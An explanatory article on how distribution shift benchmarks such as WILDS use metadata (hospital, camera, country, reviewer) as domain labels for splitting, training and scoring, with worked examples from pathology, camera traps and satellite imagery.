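# Metadata as domain labels in distribution shift benchmarks, and the variation hidden inside domains

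## What a domain is, and the three uses of a domain label

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data on which it is later tested or used. Most of machine learning assumes there is no such difference. In the usual practice, as the Stanford AI Lab describes it, a researcher collects data points, shuffles them, and puts half in a training set and half in a test set, so both halves come from the same distribution. Real deployments often break this assumption. Benchmarks of real-world distribution shift measure how much performance a model loses when that happens. They usually construct the shift from a metadata label, which records where a data point came from, such as the hospital, camera, country, or user.

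A tumour detector that works on slides from the hospitals it was trained on may do worse on slides from another hospital, because hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue and in whom they treat. Pathologists stain a section of lymph node from a patient with breast cancer and scan it into an image of about 10,000 by 20,000 pixels. Software cuts the image into small patches, and the detector classifies each patch as containing tumour or not. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes a test of this problem called Camelyon17-WILDS. It uses 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training patches. The fourth supplies 34,904 patches for validation (choosing the detector's settings and deciding when to stop training), and the fifth supplies 85,054 patches for the final test.

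### Domains as distributions

Formally, each data point is a triple $(x, y, d)$. In the tumour example $x$ is a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, $y$ records whether its central square of 32 by 32 pixels contains any tumour, and $d$ is the number of the hospital. Koh and colleagues define a domain as a group of points that all come from one fixed distribution $P_d$, and they write the training and test distributions as two mixtures of the same domains:

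$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d.$$

The weight $q_d$ is the share of domain $d$ in a mixture, so the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. The training domains are those with $q_d^{\text{train}} > 0$, and the test domains are those with $q_d^{\text{test}} > 0$. For the detector, the training weights of hospitals 1 to 3 sum to one, hospitals 4 and 5 have training weight zero, and hospital 5 has test weight one.

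The notation treats all patches from one hospital as draws from a single distribution, whatever the scanner, technician or patient, and allows only the mixture weights to change between training and test. The definition places no limit on how different $P_5$ may be from $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$. If the fifth hospital's slides had nothing in common with the others, the mixture formula would still hold, but no method could succeed. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) explains that without data from the test domain, one has to assume that some statistical regularity holds across training and test domains, and that methods differ in which regularity they assume and how they estimate it.

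### Two kinds of shift

The weights define both standard problems. If no domain has positive weight in both mixtures, the problem is domain generalization, where the model, like the tumour detector, has to perform well on domains absent from training. The usual aim is a low average error on the test distribution.

If instead every test domain also occurs in training and only the proportions change, the problem is subpopulation shift. Here the usual aim is a low error on the worst test domain, for a reason that takes one line to derive. Write $R_d(f)$ for the expected loss of a model $f$ on domain $d$. Its expected loss under any set of weights $q$ is then

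$$\sum_d q_d R_d(f) \;\le\; \max_d R_d(f),$$

with equality when all the weight falls on the worst domain. A guarantee for the worst domain therefore covers every possible change in proportions. Suppose that a model errs on 5% of points in a domain that makes up nine tenths of the training data and on 40% in the domain that makes up the rest. Its average error is 8.5%, which looks respectable, and a user population drawn wholly from the smaller domain would see 40%.

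Domain generalization has no similar guarantee. The loss at hospital 5 can't be estimated from the training data, so reducing the worst loss among hospitals 1 to 3 does not bound the loss at hospital 5 without a further assumption that links the hospitals.

Real datasets do not always fit just one of domain generalization and subpopulation shift. In CivilComments-WILDS, a set of online comments with toxicity labels, the domains are mentions of eight demographic identities such as female, Muslim or Black. All of them occur in training, so this is subpopulation shift, but the domains overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap departs from the framework. A test domain may also be so rare in training that it is nearly unseen. Some datasets are designed to combine the two problems. The goal in FMoW-WILDS, a collection of satellite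 images, is to perform well on images from later years than those in training (domain generalization) and in every region of the world (subpopulation shift).

In both problems, the training algorithm receives the domain $d$ of every training point. At test time, the model receives either $x$ alone or $x$ with $d$, depending on the application. In domain generalization, a test-time domain label is of little use by itself, because the training data contains no examples from that hospital or camera. The label becomes useful when unlabelled examples from the new domain are also available, because a method can then adapt to them. When such examples are available during training, the problem is called unsupervised domain adaptation.

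### Four training methods

Four methods recur in this literature, and they differ mainly in how they use $d$. Like Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, we split a model into a featurizer $\phi$, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier $w$, which turns features into a prediction. The whole model is $f = w \circ \phi$.

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is standard training. It minimizes the average loss $\ell$ over all $n$ training points:

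$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) \;=\; \min_f \sum_d \frac{n_d}{n}\, \hat R_d(f),$$

where $n_d$ is the number of training points in domain $d$ and $\hat R_d$ is the average loss on them. ERM ignores $d$. The right-hand form shows what ignoring it amounts to: each domain counts in proportion to how much data it happened to supply.

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) replaces the average over domains with the maximum:

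$$\min_f \; \max_{d} \; \hat R_d(f).$$

It uses $d$ to compute a separate loss for each training domain and shifts weight towards the domain with the highest loss. On the tumour data, this means optimizing for whichever of the three training hospitals the model currently performs worst on. The method was designed for subpopulation shift, where the inequality above justifies it.

CORAL keeps the average loss and adds a penalty on differences between domains in the features. With $\mu_d$ for the mean and $C_d$ for the covariance matrix of the features in domain $d$, one way to write it is

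$$\min_{w,\phi} \; \hat R(w\circ\phi) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{d<d'} \left( \|\mu_d - \mu_{d'}\|^2 + \|C_d - C_{d'}\|^2 \right).$$

Here $\hat R$ is the average training loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. CORAL uses $d$ to decide which groups of points should have similar feature statistics. If one hospital's slides are pinker than another's and the features record pinkness, their mean features differ, and the penalty pushes the featurizer to discard colour. The penalty does not involve $y$. CORAL came from domain adaptation, and researchers later applied it to domain generalization.

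Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training domain:

$$\min_{w,\phi} \sum_d \hat R_d(w\circ\phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimizes } \hat R_d(\,\cdot\circ\phi) \text{ for every training domain } d.$$

In practice, IRM replaces the constraint with a penalty of adjustable weight. It uses $d$ to check whether the relation between features and labels stays the same across domains. Suppose dark staining was associated with tumour at one hospital and with healthy tissue at another. The best classifier on a staining feature would then differ between the two hospitals, and IRM would penalize a featurizer that kept that feature. IRM was designed for domain generalization from the start.

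The domain label also affects how training examples are sampled. For the methods that use domains, Koh and colleagues sample uniformly over domains, however many examples each contains. CORAL and IRM therefore add their penalties to a reweighted version of ERM in which all domains count equally. The reweighting can be drastic, since the number of images per camera in their wildlife dataset ranges from one to 8,494. A different choice of $d$ would thus change the objective even without the penalties. CORAL and IRM also need several examples from the same domain at once to estimate its statistics, so each training batch contains only a few domains, with eight examples from each by default.

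### The WILDS benchmark

Camelyon17-WILDS is one of ten datasets in WILDS, a benchmark that Koh and colleagues released in 2020. Earlier benchmarks mostly used distribution shifts that researchers created themselves, for example by recolouring handwritten digits, or drastic ones, such as training on cartoons and testing on photographs. These shifts allow clean experiments, but a model that is robust to them may not be robust to the shifts that arise in practice.

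WILDS adapted existing datasets with the help of specialists in each field, using three criteria. First, the shift had to make a model trained by ERM perform substantially worse out-of-distribution (OOD), on data with the shift, than in-distribution (ID), on data without it. Second, the split and the score had to have real-world relevance. Training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photographs and testing it at night would not meet this criterion, because any sensible training set for a deployed detector would include night scenes. Third, the dataset had to offer what Koh and colleagues call potential leverage, something a method could plausibly use to do better. No model can generalize to arbitrary shifts, so every WILDS dataset has training data from several domains, with domain labels.

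The labels in seven of the datasets, and the number of domains that each produces, are as follows.

| Dataset | Task | Domain label | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour in tissue patches | Hospital | 5 |
| iWildCam | Identify animal species in photographs | Camera | 323 |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | Country, and urban or rural | 23 × 2 |
| FMoW | Classify land use in satellite images | Year and region | 16 × 5 |
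| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads in field images | Imaging session | 47 |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batch | 51 |
| Amazon | Predict star ratings from review text | Reviewer | 3,920 |

The Amazon figure is the sum of the splits listed in the paper's appendix: 1,252 reviewers for training, 1,334 for validation and 1,334 for testing. The main text gives 5,008 training users, but the appendix is the safer source because its reviewer counts match its review counts (100,050 test reviews at exactly 75 per reviewer make 1,334 reviewers). The products in the table also need careful reading, since FMoW has 80 combinations of year and region but its training data covers only five regions.

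WILDS comes with a software package that loads the data and computes the scores. In the original baselines for its public leaderboard, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO seldom beat ERM. The leaderboard is no longer actively maintained, according to the WILDS package page.

### Dividing, training and scoring

Researchers use domain labels for three purposes that are easy to confuse: to split the data into training and test sets, to group the training data for methods such as Group DRO or CORAL, and to group the test data for scoring, for example to report performance on the worst group instead of the average. One label can serve all three purposes, but in WILDS it often does not. The word "domain" can be misleading here because it suggests that one label serves all three.

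| Dataset | Split by | Baseline methods group by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | Hospital | Average over patches |
| iWildCam | Camera | Camera | Average over species |
| RxRx1 | Batch | Batch | Average over images |
| PovertyMap | Country | Country | Worse of urban and rural |
| FMoW | Year | Year | Worst region |
| GlobalWheat | Country | Imaging session | Average over sessions |
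| Amazon | Reviewer | Reviewer | Reviewer at the 10th percentile |

FMoW uses the two parts of its domain label, year and region, for different purposes. Training images date from before 2013, validation images from 2013 to 2015, and test images from 2016 onwards, while all five regions appear in every split. Koh and colleagues treat the years as the domains when training with CORAL, IRM and Group DRO. Group DRO therefore tries to lower the loss on the worst training year, but the headline score is accuracy in the worst region.

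A method can meet one of those goals and fail completely at the other. Suppose that one region supplied 2% of the images in every year and that the model got all of them wrong. These mistakes would raise each year's error by no more than two percentage points, and by about the same amount in all years, so a method that compares years would have little to correct. A poor worst-region score for Group DRO with years as its groups is evidence about the effect of protecting the worst year, and much weaker evidence about what Group DRO could do with regions as its groups.

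GlobalWheat splits its data by country but groups its training data by imaging session. Each session, which the dataset treats as a domain, covers one place, time and sensor, and there are 47 sessions from 12 countries. The split puts 18 European sessions in training, eight from Asia and Africa in validation, and 21 from Australia and North America in testing. Every test session therefore comes from a new country, which is a bigger change than a new session in a familiar country. Group DRO receives the 18 training sessions as 18 domains, but 13 of them come from France, and a single French institute, Arvalis, ran 12 of those. The training set covers only five countries, so the count of 18 overstates the variety available to a method meant to cope with new countries.

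The scoring group matters just as much there. Koh and colleagues average the accuracy within each session and then average over sessions, because the sessions differ greatly in size (one test session has 200 images and another has 14). Australia supplies 423 of the 1,434 test images, or about 30%, but 11 of the 21 test sessions, so it determines 52% of the score. If they had averaged by country instead, Australia would have counted for 25%, the same as Canada, the United States and Mexico. Averaging by image, session or country is defensible, but a model that does unusually well or badly on Australian wheat would score differently under each.

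PovertyMap resembles FMoW. It uses countries for splitting and training, and the urban or rural label for scoring. Amazon uses the reviewer for all three purposes, but it scores models on the reviewer at the 10th percentile of performance, whereas Group DRO minimizes the loss on the single worst group. CivilComments differs most from Amazon. It splits the data by news article, keeping all comments on an article together, although articles are not domains in the benchmark's sense. It uses demographic identities only for training and scoring.

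Even ERM makes some use of the domain labels. Its objective contains no $d$, but Koh and colleagues choose its settings and stopping point on validation data that, in most of the datasets, consists of held-out domains. They describe this as an implicit and very mild use of the metadata.

The WILDS software separates these uses more clearly than the terminology does. The package fixes the split and the scoring code, but the user defines the training groups with a separate component, the Grouper, by naming the metadata fields to combine. Someone could train Group DRO on FMoW with regions as groups, or with every pairing of year and region, without changing the test set or the scoring method. A description of a "Group DRO on FMoW" experiment is therefore incomplete unless it includes the grouping.

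## The case for using hospitals, cameras, countries and users as domains

The argument for metadata labels has four premises. Developers release models to new hospitals, cameras, countries and users, so the label matches the unit of deployment. The label exists before anyone trains a model, so nobody can fit it to a model's errors. It takes little effort to record. And when a researcher holds out whole units, a model can't score well just by recognizing where a data point came from. All four are mostly true, though WILDS contains exceptions to several.

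### The unit of deployment

A test score is useful to the extent that the test resembles later use. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) apply this to biomedical data with the rule that researchers should hold out whatever will be new when the model is in use. Suppose a researcher has brain recordings from 30 people, cut into 600 short segments. For a claim about new people, Baygin and colleagues count 30 independent units, not 600. By the same rule, a company that wants to sell a tumour detector to hospitals that supplied no slides has to hold out hospitals. If it held out patients but let every hospital appear in both training and test data, it would measure performance on new patients at hospitals already in the training data.

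Sometimes the right thing to measure is performance on the same domains used for training. A hospital that trains a detector for its own pathologists gains little from a test on other hospitals. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of models that predict the motion of very small drones, similarly concedes that a random split is not invalid in itself and that its suitability depends on the aim, which in that case was to predict new flights.

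Koh and colleagues divide their criterion of real-world relevance into three parts: the data, the task and its score, and the shift between training and test. Metadata labels are relevant to the data and the shift. Data, including their labels, are realistic if a developer could plausibly collect them for a real application. It is realistic for a method to require each slide's hospital, for example, because hospitals keep that record. A shift is realistic if both the training and the test distribution could arise in deployment. Realism is a matter of degree and depends on context. Images from state-of-the-art equipment are realistic for a well-equipped hospital, but perhaps not for a clinic with older machines.

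There is a case for holding out whole domains when labelled data from a new domain is expensive, or when new domains keep appearing. Poverty mapping is an example of the first condition. In most African countries at least four years pass between nationally representative surveys of consumption or wealth, and seven countries had either never run one or had gaps of more than a decade. A model that estimates wealth from satellite images is most useful where no survey exists, and because these surveys are national, the true values are missing for whole countries. Cameras and users meet the second condition, because ecologists keep installing cameras and people keep opening accounts.

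Even when a domain label names the right kind of unit, the split can test an easy version of deployment. The wildlife dataset in WILDS has cameras in several countries, and Koh and colleagues assign them to training and test at random, so a typical test camera probably has training cameras in the same country. A good score is evidence that a model will work on the next camera in an existing network, but much weaker evidence that it will work on the first camera in a new region. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that accuracy sometimes collapses in new regions because the backgrounds change and unfamiliar species appear.

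### A label that predates the model

Metadata labels define test groups independently of any model's mistakes. The fifth Dutch hospital in Camelyon17-WILDS was a separate hospital before anyone trained a detector on the other slides, and every research group that uses the label gets the same division of the data. If a researcher instead defined a test group as the images that a reference model got wrong, that model would score zero on the group by construction, and any model that made different mistakes would look more robust.

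This protects the assignment of individual data points, but not the choice of label or dataset. WILDS admits only datasets on which ERM loses a lot of performance, so Koh and colleagues left others out. Their appendix on shifts without performance drops lists Yelp reviews across users, driving scenes across locations, and Amazon reviews across product categories and time. Amazon reviews qualified for WILDS with the reviewer as the label, but would not have qualified with the product category. Performance also drops across users on Amazon reviews but not on Yelp reviews. The drops in WILDS show that boundaries between users or places can matter, but they are a poor guide to how much such boundaries usually matter, because the selection favoured large drops.

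Using metadata as domain labels also saves annotation work. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) asked between three and ten crowdworkers to draw boxes around the animals in each image of a wildlife dataset, but needed none to identify the camera that took it. Coarse labels can also remain usable when data is altered to protect privacy. The survey programme behind PovertyMap displaces the coordinates of urban locations by up to 2 km and of rural ones by up to 10 km, but researchers can still group the villages by country. Labels about people are the exception. Koh and colleagues point out that a developer may have demographic information for only some users.

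### Recognizing the source

A model can do well on a shuffled test set without learning the task if it can tell where each data point came from and if the sources differ in how often each class occurs. This is source leakage. In the extreme case, a model identifies the hospital $d$ behind every image and predicts whichever class is most common there. Under a random split, its accuracy is

$$\sum_d q_d \max_y P_d(y),$$

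where $q_d$ is the share of images from hospital $d$ and $P_d(y)$ is the share of class $y$ among them. Say that two hospitals supply equal numbers of slides, and that a mutation occurs in 90% of patients at one and 10% at the other. The model is then right 90% of the time while knowing nothing about what the mutation looks like. Without the hospital it would be right 50% of the time. At a third hospital the rule has nothing to work with. If the classes were equally common at every hospital, on the other hand, this shortcut would gain the model nothing.

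Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, looked for this problem in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a collection of over 20,000 digital tissue slides from many institutions. They found that patients' age, ancestry, tumour type and other characteristics differed between institutions. They also trained a neural network to identify the institution from the slide and measured its AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six cancer types. Standard techniques for evening out stain colour lowered it, but it stayed above 0.850 with every technique tested.

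Networks pick up this signature even when nobody trains them to. In *Biased data, biased AI*, which covers more than 140 of the institutions, features from a network trained on non-medical images were enough to identify a slide's institution with 70% accuracy. Features from a network trained to classify cancer types on TCGA slides reached more than 86%.

Since colour correction did not remove the signature, Howard and colleagues changed the split so that it would be of no use. They compared two versions of threefold cross-validation, a procedure in which a model trains on two thirds of the data and makes predictions on the rest, with each third taking its turn as the test set. The standard version ignores institutions. The "preserved-site" version puts all patients from one institution in the same fold. A random assignment of institutions could leave most of the positive cases in one fold,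 so they chose the assignment by quadratic programming. One way to write the problem is

$$\min_z \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_c \Big( \sum_s z_{sk}\, n_{sc} - \tfrac{1}{3} N_c \Big)^2, \qquad z_{sk} \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_k z_{sk} = 1.$$

Here $n_{sc}$ is the number of patients of class $c$ at institution $s$, $N_c$ is the total for that class, and $z_{sk}$ equals one if institution $s$ goes into fold $k$. For 32 of the 58 characteristics they studied, this gave folds with exactly the same class counts as the standard version. For seven, at least one fold had a class count that was off by more than ten patients. All seven were in the colorectal data, which came from fewer institutions.

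Keeping institutions together lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 characteristics that models could predict under standard cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUROC, and 20 were no longer detectable. The AUROC for predicting genetic ancestry in breast cancer patients fell from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to guessing. It hardly changed for characteristics that pathologists can see in the tissue, such as whether a breast cancer is lobular or ductal. The University of Chicago was the only contributor of breast cancer slides where most patients had African ancestry. Models from standard cross-validation more often misclassified its patients of European ancestry as African, as we would expect if the models had learned to recognize the hospital. That comparison involved only three such patients, so it is suggestive at best.

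Leakage may not explain the whole decline. A preserved-site model is also trained on data from fewer institutions, and so on less variety. Howard and colleagues warn that their method can hide a true biological association if it exists at only one institution. Some AUROCs also fell well below 0.5, which is about the average for a model with no information. The AUROC for one mutation in squamous lung cancer went from 0.614 to 0.386. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that chance may have affected the results for the rare mutations they studied. But whether a decline comes from a lost shortcut or a lack of variety matters little for predicting how a model will do at a new hospital, since both would lower performance there too.

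The amount of leakage can differ greatly even between studies of the same task. *EMFE* (2026), a paper on detecting malaria in images of blood cells, quotes two earlier comparisons between splitting by cell and splitting by patient. Keeping each patient's cells together lowered accuracy from 98.61% to 95.90% in a study by Rajaraman and colleagues, and from 96.90% to 78.00% in one by Yu and colleagues. The error rate roughly tripled in the first study and rose sevenfold in the second. Splitting by patient can still leave features specific to a hospital in both the training and test sets, so a claim about new hospitals requires splitting by hospital.

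### Seen and unseen cameras and countries

The experiment in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* was designed to change little except whether the model had seen the camera before. Beery, Van Horn and Perona picked 20 camera locations at random from the American Southwest, which gave them 57,868 images and 15 classes of animal. They used ten cameras for training, one for validation and nine as unseen test cameras. For the seen cameras, they trained on images from even days and tested on images from odd days. Splitting the images at a single date would have added seasonal changes in vegetation and wildlife to the comparison.

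*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) tested a classifier on camera-trap images. On images that contained an animal, the error was 19.06% at cameras seen in training and 41.04% at unseen ones. Cropping each image to the animal, which removes most of the background, lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at unseen cameras was still more than twice as high. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, and the paper concludes that it probably did not account for the gap. Using all the available training images from the same cameras instead of half raised accuracy at unseen cameras by only 0.4 percentage points. Increasing the number of training cameras from two to ten also helped little, although the paper predicts that the gap would narrow with far more than ten. The dataset is still used to test geographic shift, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

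Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, which have to find an animal without naming its species, and the gap was much smaller even though the cameras and the split were the same. On single frames, the detectors' mean average precision (a score out of 100 that combines missed animals with false alarms) was about 77 at seen cameras and 71 at unseen ones. When Beery and colleagues took the most confident detection from each burst of frames, the two scores were almost equal, at around 85.

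For countries, the best evidence in WILDS comes from an extra experiment on PovertyMap. The official split trains on about 10,000 images from 13 or 14 African countries and tests on four or five others, and Koh and colleagues repeat this over five different divisions of the countries. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual wealth. An ERM model trained on the official split reached 0.82 on held-out images from its training countries and 0.78 on the unseen countries. They then trained on the same number of images drawn from all 23 countries, so that the model saw fewer images per country but more countries. The correlation on the test countries rose to 0.83, and so did the correlation on the original training countries. The test countries were therefore not inherently harder, and the model did not have to sacrifice one set of countries for the other. (The gain was larger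 within rural areas.)

These are baseline scores from the original benchmark, and a gain of 0.05 is modest next to standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.04 across the five divisions. Much of that spread reflects how hard each division is, so it makes the comparison look noisier than it is. A more serious problem is that neighbouring villages tend to be similarly wealthy, and a training set drawn from every country probably includes neighbours of the test villages. Some of the gain may therefore come from having seen nearby villages rather than the country as a whole. Koh and colleagues concede a similar problem with their in-distribution test sets, where images can overlap with training images. The study that introduced the original dataset prevented such overlap and reported a much smaller drop at national borders.

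### Scaffolds, identities and reviewers

Three labels in WILDS fit the argument less well than hospitals do. In OGB-MolPCBA, where the task is to predict the biological activity of molecules, the label is the scaffold, a cluster of molecules with a similar two-dimensional structure. Nobody records a scaffold at the source, because software computes it from the molecule itself. The domain is therefore a function of the input, $d = g(x)$, and it follows that

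$$P(y \mid x, d) = P(y \mid x).$$

Each molecule belongs to only one scaffold, so scaffolds can differ only in which molecules they contain, and hence in how often those molecules are active. Two hospitals, by contrast, could in principle label identical patches differently.

The deployment argument still holds up well for scaffolds. Chemists use these models to search for new drugs, so they want predictions for molecules unlike the known ones, and a scaffold split holds out such molecules for testing. The average precision of an ERM model was 34.4% under a random split and 27.2% under the scaffold split. The two figures come from different test molecules, but Koh and colleagues think they understate the gap, since a random split also puts many unfamiliar scaffolds in the test set. Scaffolds are harder to treat as distributions, because each of the 43,793 test scaffolds contains exactly one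 molecule, and nobody can estimate a distribution, or a model's performance on it, from one example.

The identity labels in CivilComments-WILDS describe a comment's content rather than its origin. The deployment argument doesn't apply to them, because no platform deploys a toxicity filter only to comments that mention Muslims. Assigning them also takes extra work, since a person or a program has to read each comment. Koh and colleagues chose them because earlier research had found that toxicity classifiers associate certain identities with toxicity. One argument for hospital labels is that they are chosen without knowledge of models' errors, but here that knowledge makes the labels better suited to checking whether a filter treats comments about different groups equally well.

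An Amazon reviewer ID records who wrote a review, and new reviewers keep arriving. But one person may review shoes, mattresses and phone chargers, so the "single distribution" behind a reviewer is itself a mixture of products. The average accuracy of an ERM model was only slightly lower on new reviewers (71.9%) than on reviewers from the training set (74.7%). Accuracy varied far more among the new reviewers, from 12% to 100%. The sample also doesn't represent the newly arrived reviewers who justify using reviewers as domains, because Koh and colleagues kept only people with at least 150 reviews after filtering.

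### Administrative units and the causes of error

The main objection to all of these labels except the scaffold and the identity is that they are administrative. A model's errors need not follow the boundaries between hospitals, since different hospitals may use the same type of scanner and a single hospital may use several types. Much of the evidence above fits the objection. Unseen cameras more than doubled the error in naming species but barely affected the detection of animals across a burst of frames. Keeping each institution's data together eliminated the ability to predict ancestry in breast cancer but had little effect on the prediction of tumour type. If the boundary itself caused errors, we would expect its effect to be more even across tasks.

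One argument for using administrative units as domains is that models are deployed by administrative unit too. A hospital that buys a detector uses it on its own patients, with its own staff and scanners. Its managers want to know how well the detector will work there. If the held-out hospitals in a benchmark resemble theirs, results from several of them are relevant evidence, even if nobody knows why performance varied.

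This reply is convincing for splitting data, and for scoring models when someone is responsible for each unit, as managers are for a hospital. It is a much weaker argument for using the same labels in training. CORAL and IRM use differences between labelled groups to determine what the model should ignore. Hospitals buy software one at a time, but that is no reason to think the differences between them are the ones that cause errors. Comparing groups also can't reveal a problem that is equally common in all of them, as with the years in FMoW-WILDS.

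## What differs between two hospitals, cameras or countries

A tumour detector may lose accuracy at a new hospital because of unfamiliar dyes, an unfamiliar scanner, patients with more advanced cancer, or pathologists with a stricter definition of tumour. The metadata label is just a new hospital number in all four cases, although the remedies differ. Varying the colours of the training images may fix a problem with dyes, but it doesn't correct for pathologists who apply a different standard.

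### Inputs, class frequencies and labels

There are two ways to factor a domain's distribution $P_d$ of inputs $x$ and labels $y$:

$$P_d(x,y) = P_d(x)\,P_d(y\mid x) = P_d(y)\,P_d(x\mid y).$$

Domains can differ in their inputs alone:

$$P_1(x) \neq P_2(x), \qquad P_1(y\mid x) = P_2(y\mid x).$$

A laboratory that leaves tissue in the dye for longer produces darker patches, but this doesn't change whether the tissue contains a tumour. One model could therefore in principle serve both hospitals. A model trained only at the hospital with lighter patches fails at the other only because it never learned to classify dark ones.

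Label shift is a difference in how often each class occurs, while each class looks the same as before:

$$P_1(y) \neq P_2(y), \qquad P_1(x\mid y) = P_2(x\mid y).$$

This changes the best prediction even for an image that looks entirely familiar. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two classes in domain $d$ are

$$\frac{P_d(y\mid x)}{P_d(y'\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid y)}{P(x\mid y')}\cdot\frac{P_d(y)}{P_d(y')}.$$

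Suppose a certain blurred shape is twice as likely to appear in a photo of a deer as in a photo of a boar. At a camera that photographs the two equally often, the odds that the shape is a deer are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%, so the best guess is deer. At a camera where one animal in ten is a deer and the rest are boar, the odds are 2 to 9, or 18%, so the best guess is boar.

The relation between input and label can also differ on its own, so that $P_1(y\mid x) \neq P_2(y\mid x)$ even when the inputs and class frequencies match. This happens when people label the same thing differently. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling et al., 2026) describes a competition on finding dividing cells in tissue slides. The first two pathologists who labelled the test data reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If one hospital relied on the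 first pathologist and another on the second, a model that saw only the image could not match both hospitals' labels.

Real domains usually differ in several of these ways at once, and none of the three is itself a cause. A hospital that treats sicker patients may supply more tumour patches and larger tumours, which changes both $P_d(y)$ and $P_d(x\mid y)$. The same difference can also have different causes. For example, patches can be dark because of the dye, the scanner or a thicker slice of tissue.

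### Stain, scanner and patients in Camelyon17

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) lists technical differences between hospitals: how clinicians take the biopsy, how the laboratory prepares, slices and stains the tissue, and which machine scans the slices. These steps need not vary together, since two hospitals that use different dyes may own the same model of scanner.

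Hospitals also differ in their patients. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) reports that most patients at two of the three Camelyon17 training hospitals had breast cancer at stage pN1, while nearly half of those at the third had the later stage pN2. The stage depends on the number and size of the tumours in the lymph nodes, and it correlates with other visible features of the tissue. Camelyon17-WILDS has only ten slides per hospital, so the mix of stages can depend heavily on which patients were sampled.

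Stain colour and cancer stage therefore both vary by hospital, but only stage is informative about tumours in general. Three training hospitals are too few to separate the two. The hospital with more advanced cancers also has its own stain, so a model can learn to associate that stain with how advanced tumours look. More patches from the same three hospitals would not remove this association, because they would have the same pairing of stain and patients. Adding a fourth hospital with a similar stain but earlier-stage patients would help.

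### Background, angle and species in iWildCam

A camera trap stays in one place, so all its photographs have nearly the same background. A camera mounted low on a tree photographs legs and bellies, while a higher one photographs backs. These differences in background and angle change the inputs between cameras. Location also causes label shift, because it determines which animals walk past. The training cameras in iWildCam include some in dry Kenyan savanna and one in a leafy Guatemalan forest, where a wild elephant is very unlikely to appear.

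In the experiment by Beery, Van Horn and Perona, much of the accuracy gap between seen and unseen cameras remained after cropping, and the two test sets had a similar mix of species, so neither the background nor the species mix explains the whole gap in that dataset. Angle, distance and lighting may contribute, since cropping does not remove them. The species mix probably matters more in iWildCam, whose cameras stand on several continents.

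The background of a camera trap photo can show whether the site is forest or savanna. This is a real clue to the species, and sometimes the best one available, because many animals are blurred or half hidden. The background also contains details specific to that site, such as the number of trees in the frame, that don't help identify the species.

### Africa before 2013 and from 2016 on

FMoW, the satellite dataset, has the clearest example of a label that looks like an explanation but isn't one. In the original WILDS baselines, an ERM model trained on images from before 2013 had the following accuracy:

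| Test images | Africa | Americas |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | 69.1% | 61.4% |
| From 2016 on | 32.3% | 55.7% |

(The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures for the later images, 32.8% and 55.3%.) The model did better in Africa than in the Americas on images from its own period (top row), but worse on later images (bottom row). Accuracy fell between the two periods by 5.7 points in the Americas and 36.8 in Africa, so neither region nor time alone explains the large drop on later African images.

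Koh and colleagues also trained a model on images from both periods, which raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%. Suitable training data could therefore have prevented much of the loss, and the later African images can't simply be impossible to classify. The experiment does not identify the cause of the loss, because the recent images introduce new buildings, new class frequencies and any change in how people labelled the sites at the same time.

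Class frequencies are a plausible candidate, because Koh and colleagues found that they differ between Africa and the other regions. To see how much they could matter, write $a_d(y)$ for a model's accuracy on class $y$ in domain $d$. The difference in overall accuracy between two domains is then

$$A_2 - A_1 = \sum_y \big(P_2(y)-P_1(y)\big)\,a_1(y) \;+\; \sum_y P_2(y)\,\big(a_2(y)-a_1(y)\big).$$

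The first sum is the effect of a different class mix, and the second is the effect of recognizing the same classes better or worse. In an invented example with two classes, a model gets one right 90% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If the hard class grows from 30% of the images to 80%, overall accuracy falls from 69% to 34%. This fall is almost as large as the African drop, even though the model recognizes each class as well as before.

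The example shows only that such an explanation is possible. A class mix peculiar to Africa cannot by itself explain a fall in performance there, because the model did well in Africa before 2013. Either the African mix must also have changed over time, or the model must have become worse at classes that are common there. The domain label "Africa" does not distinguish between these possibilities. If the mix changed, the class frequencies need to be estimated again, whereas poorer recognition calls for recent labelled images.

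### Keeping the habitat and discarding the trees

Methods such as CORAL penalize features that vary between domains, on the theory that they are unreliable. Gao and colleagues point out that some of these features are reliable, and sort an image's features by two criteria.

| | Same in every domain | Varies by domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps to predict the label** | The animal itself | Habitat, cancer stage |
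| **Does not help** | Which way the animal faces | Position of the trees, stain colour |

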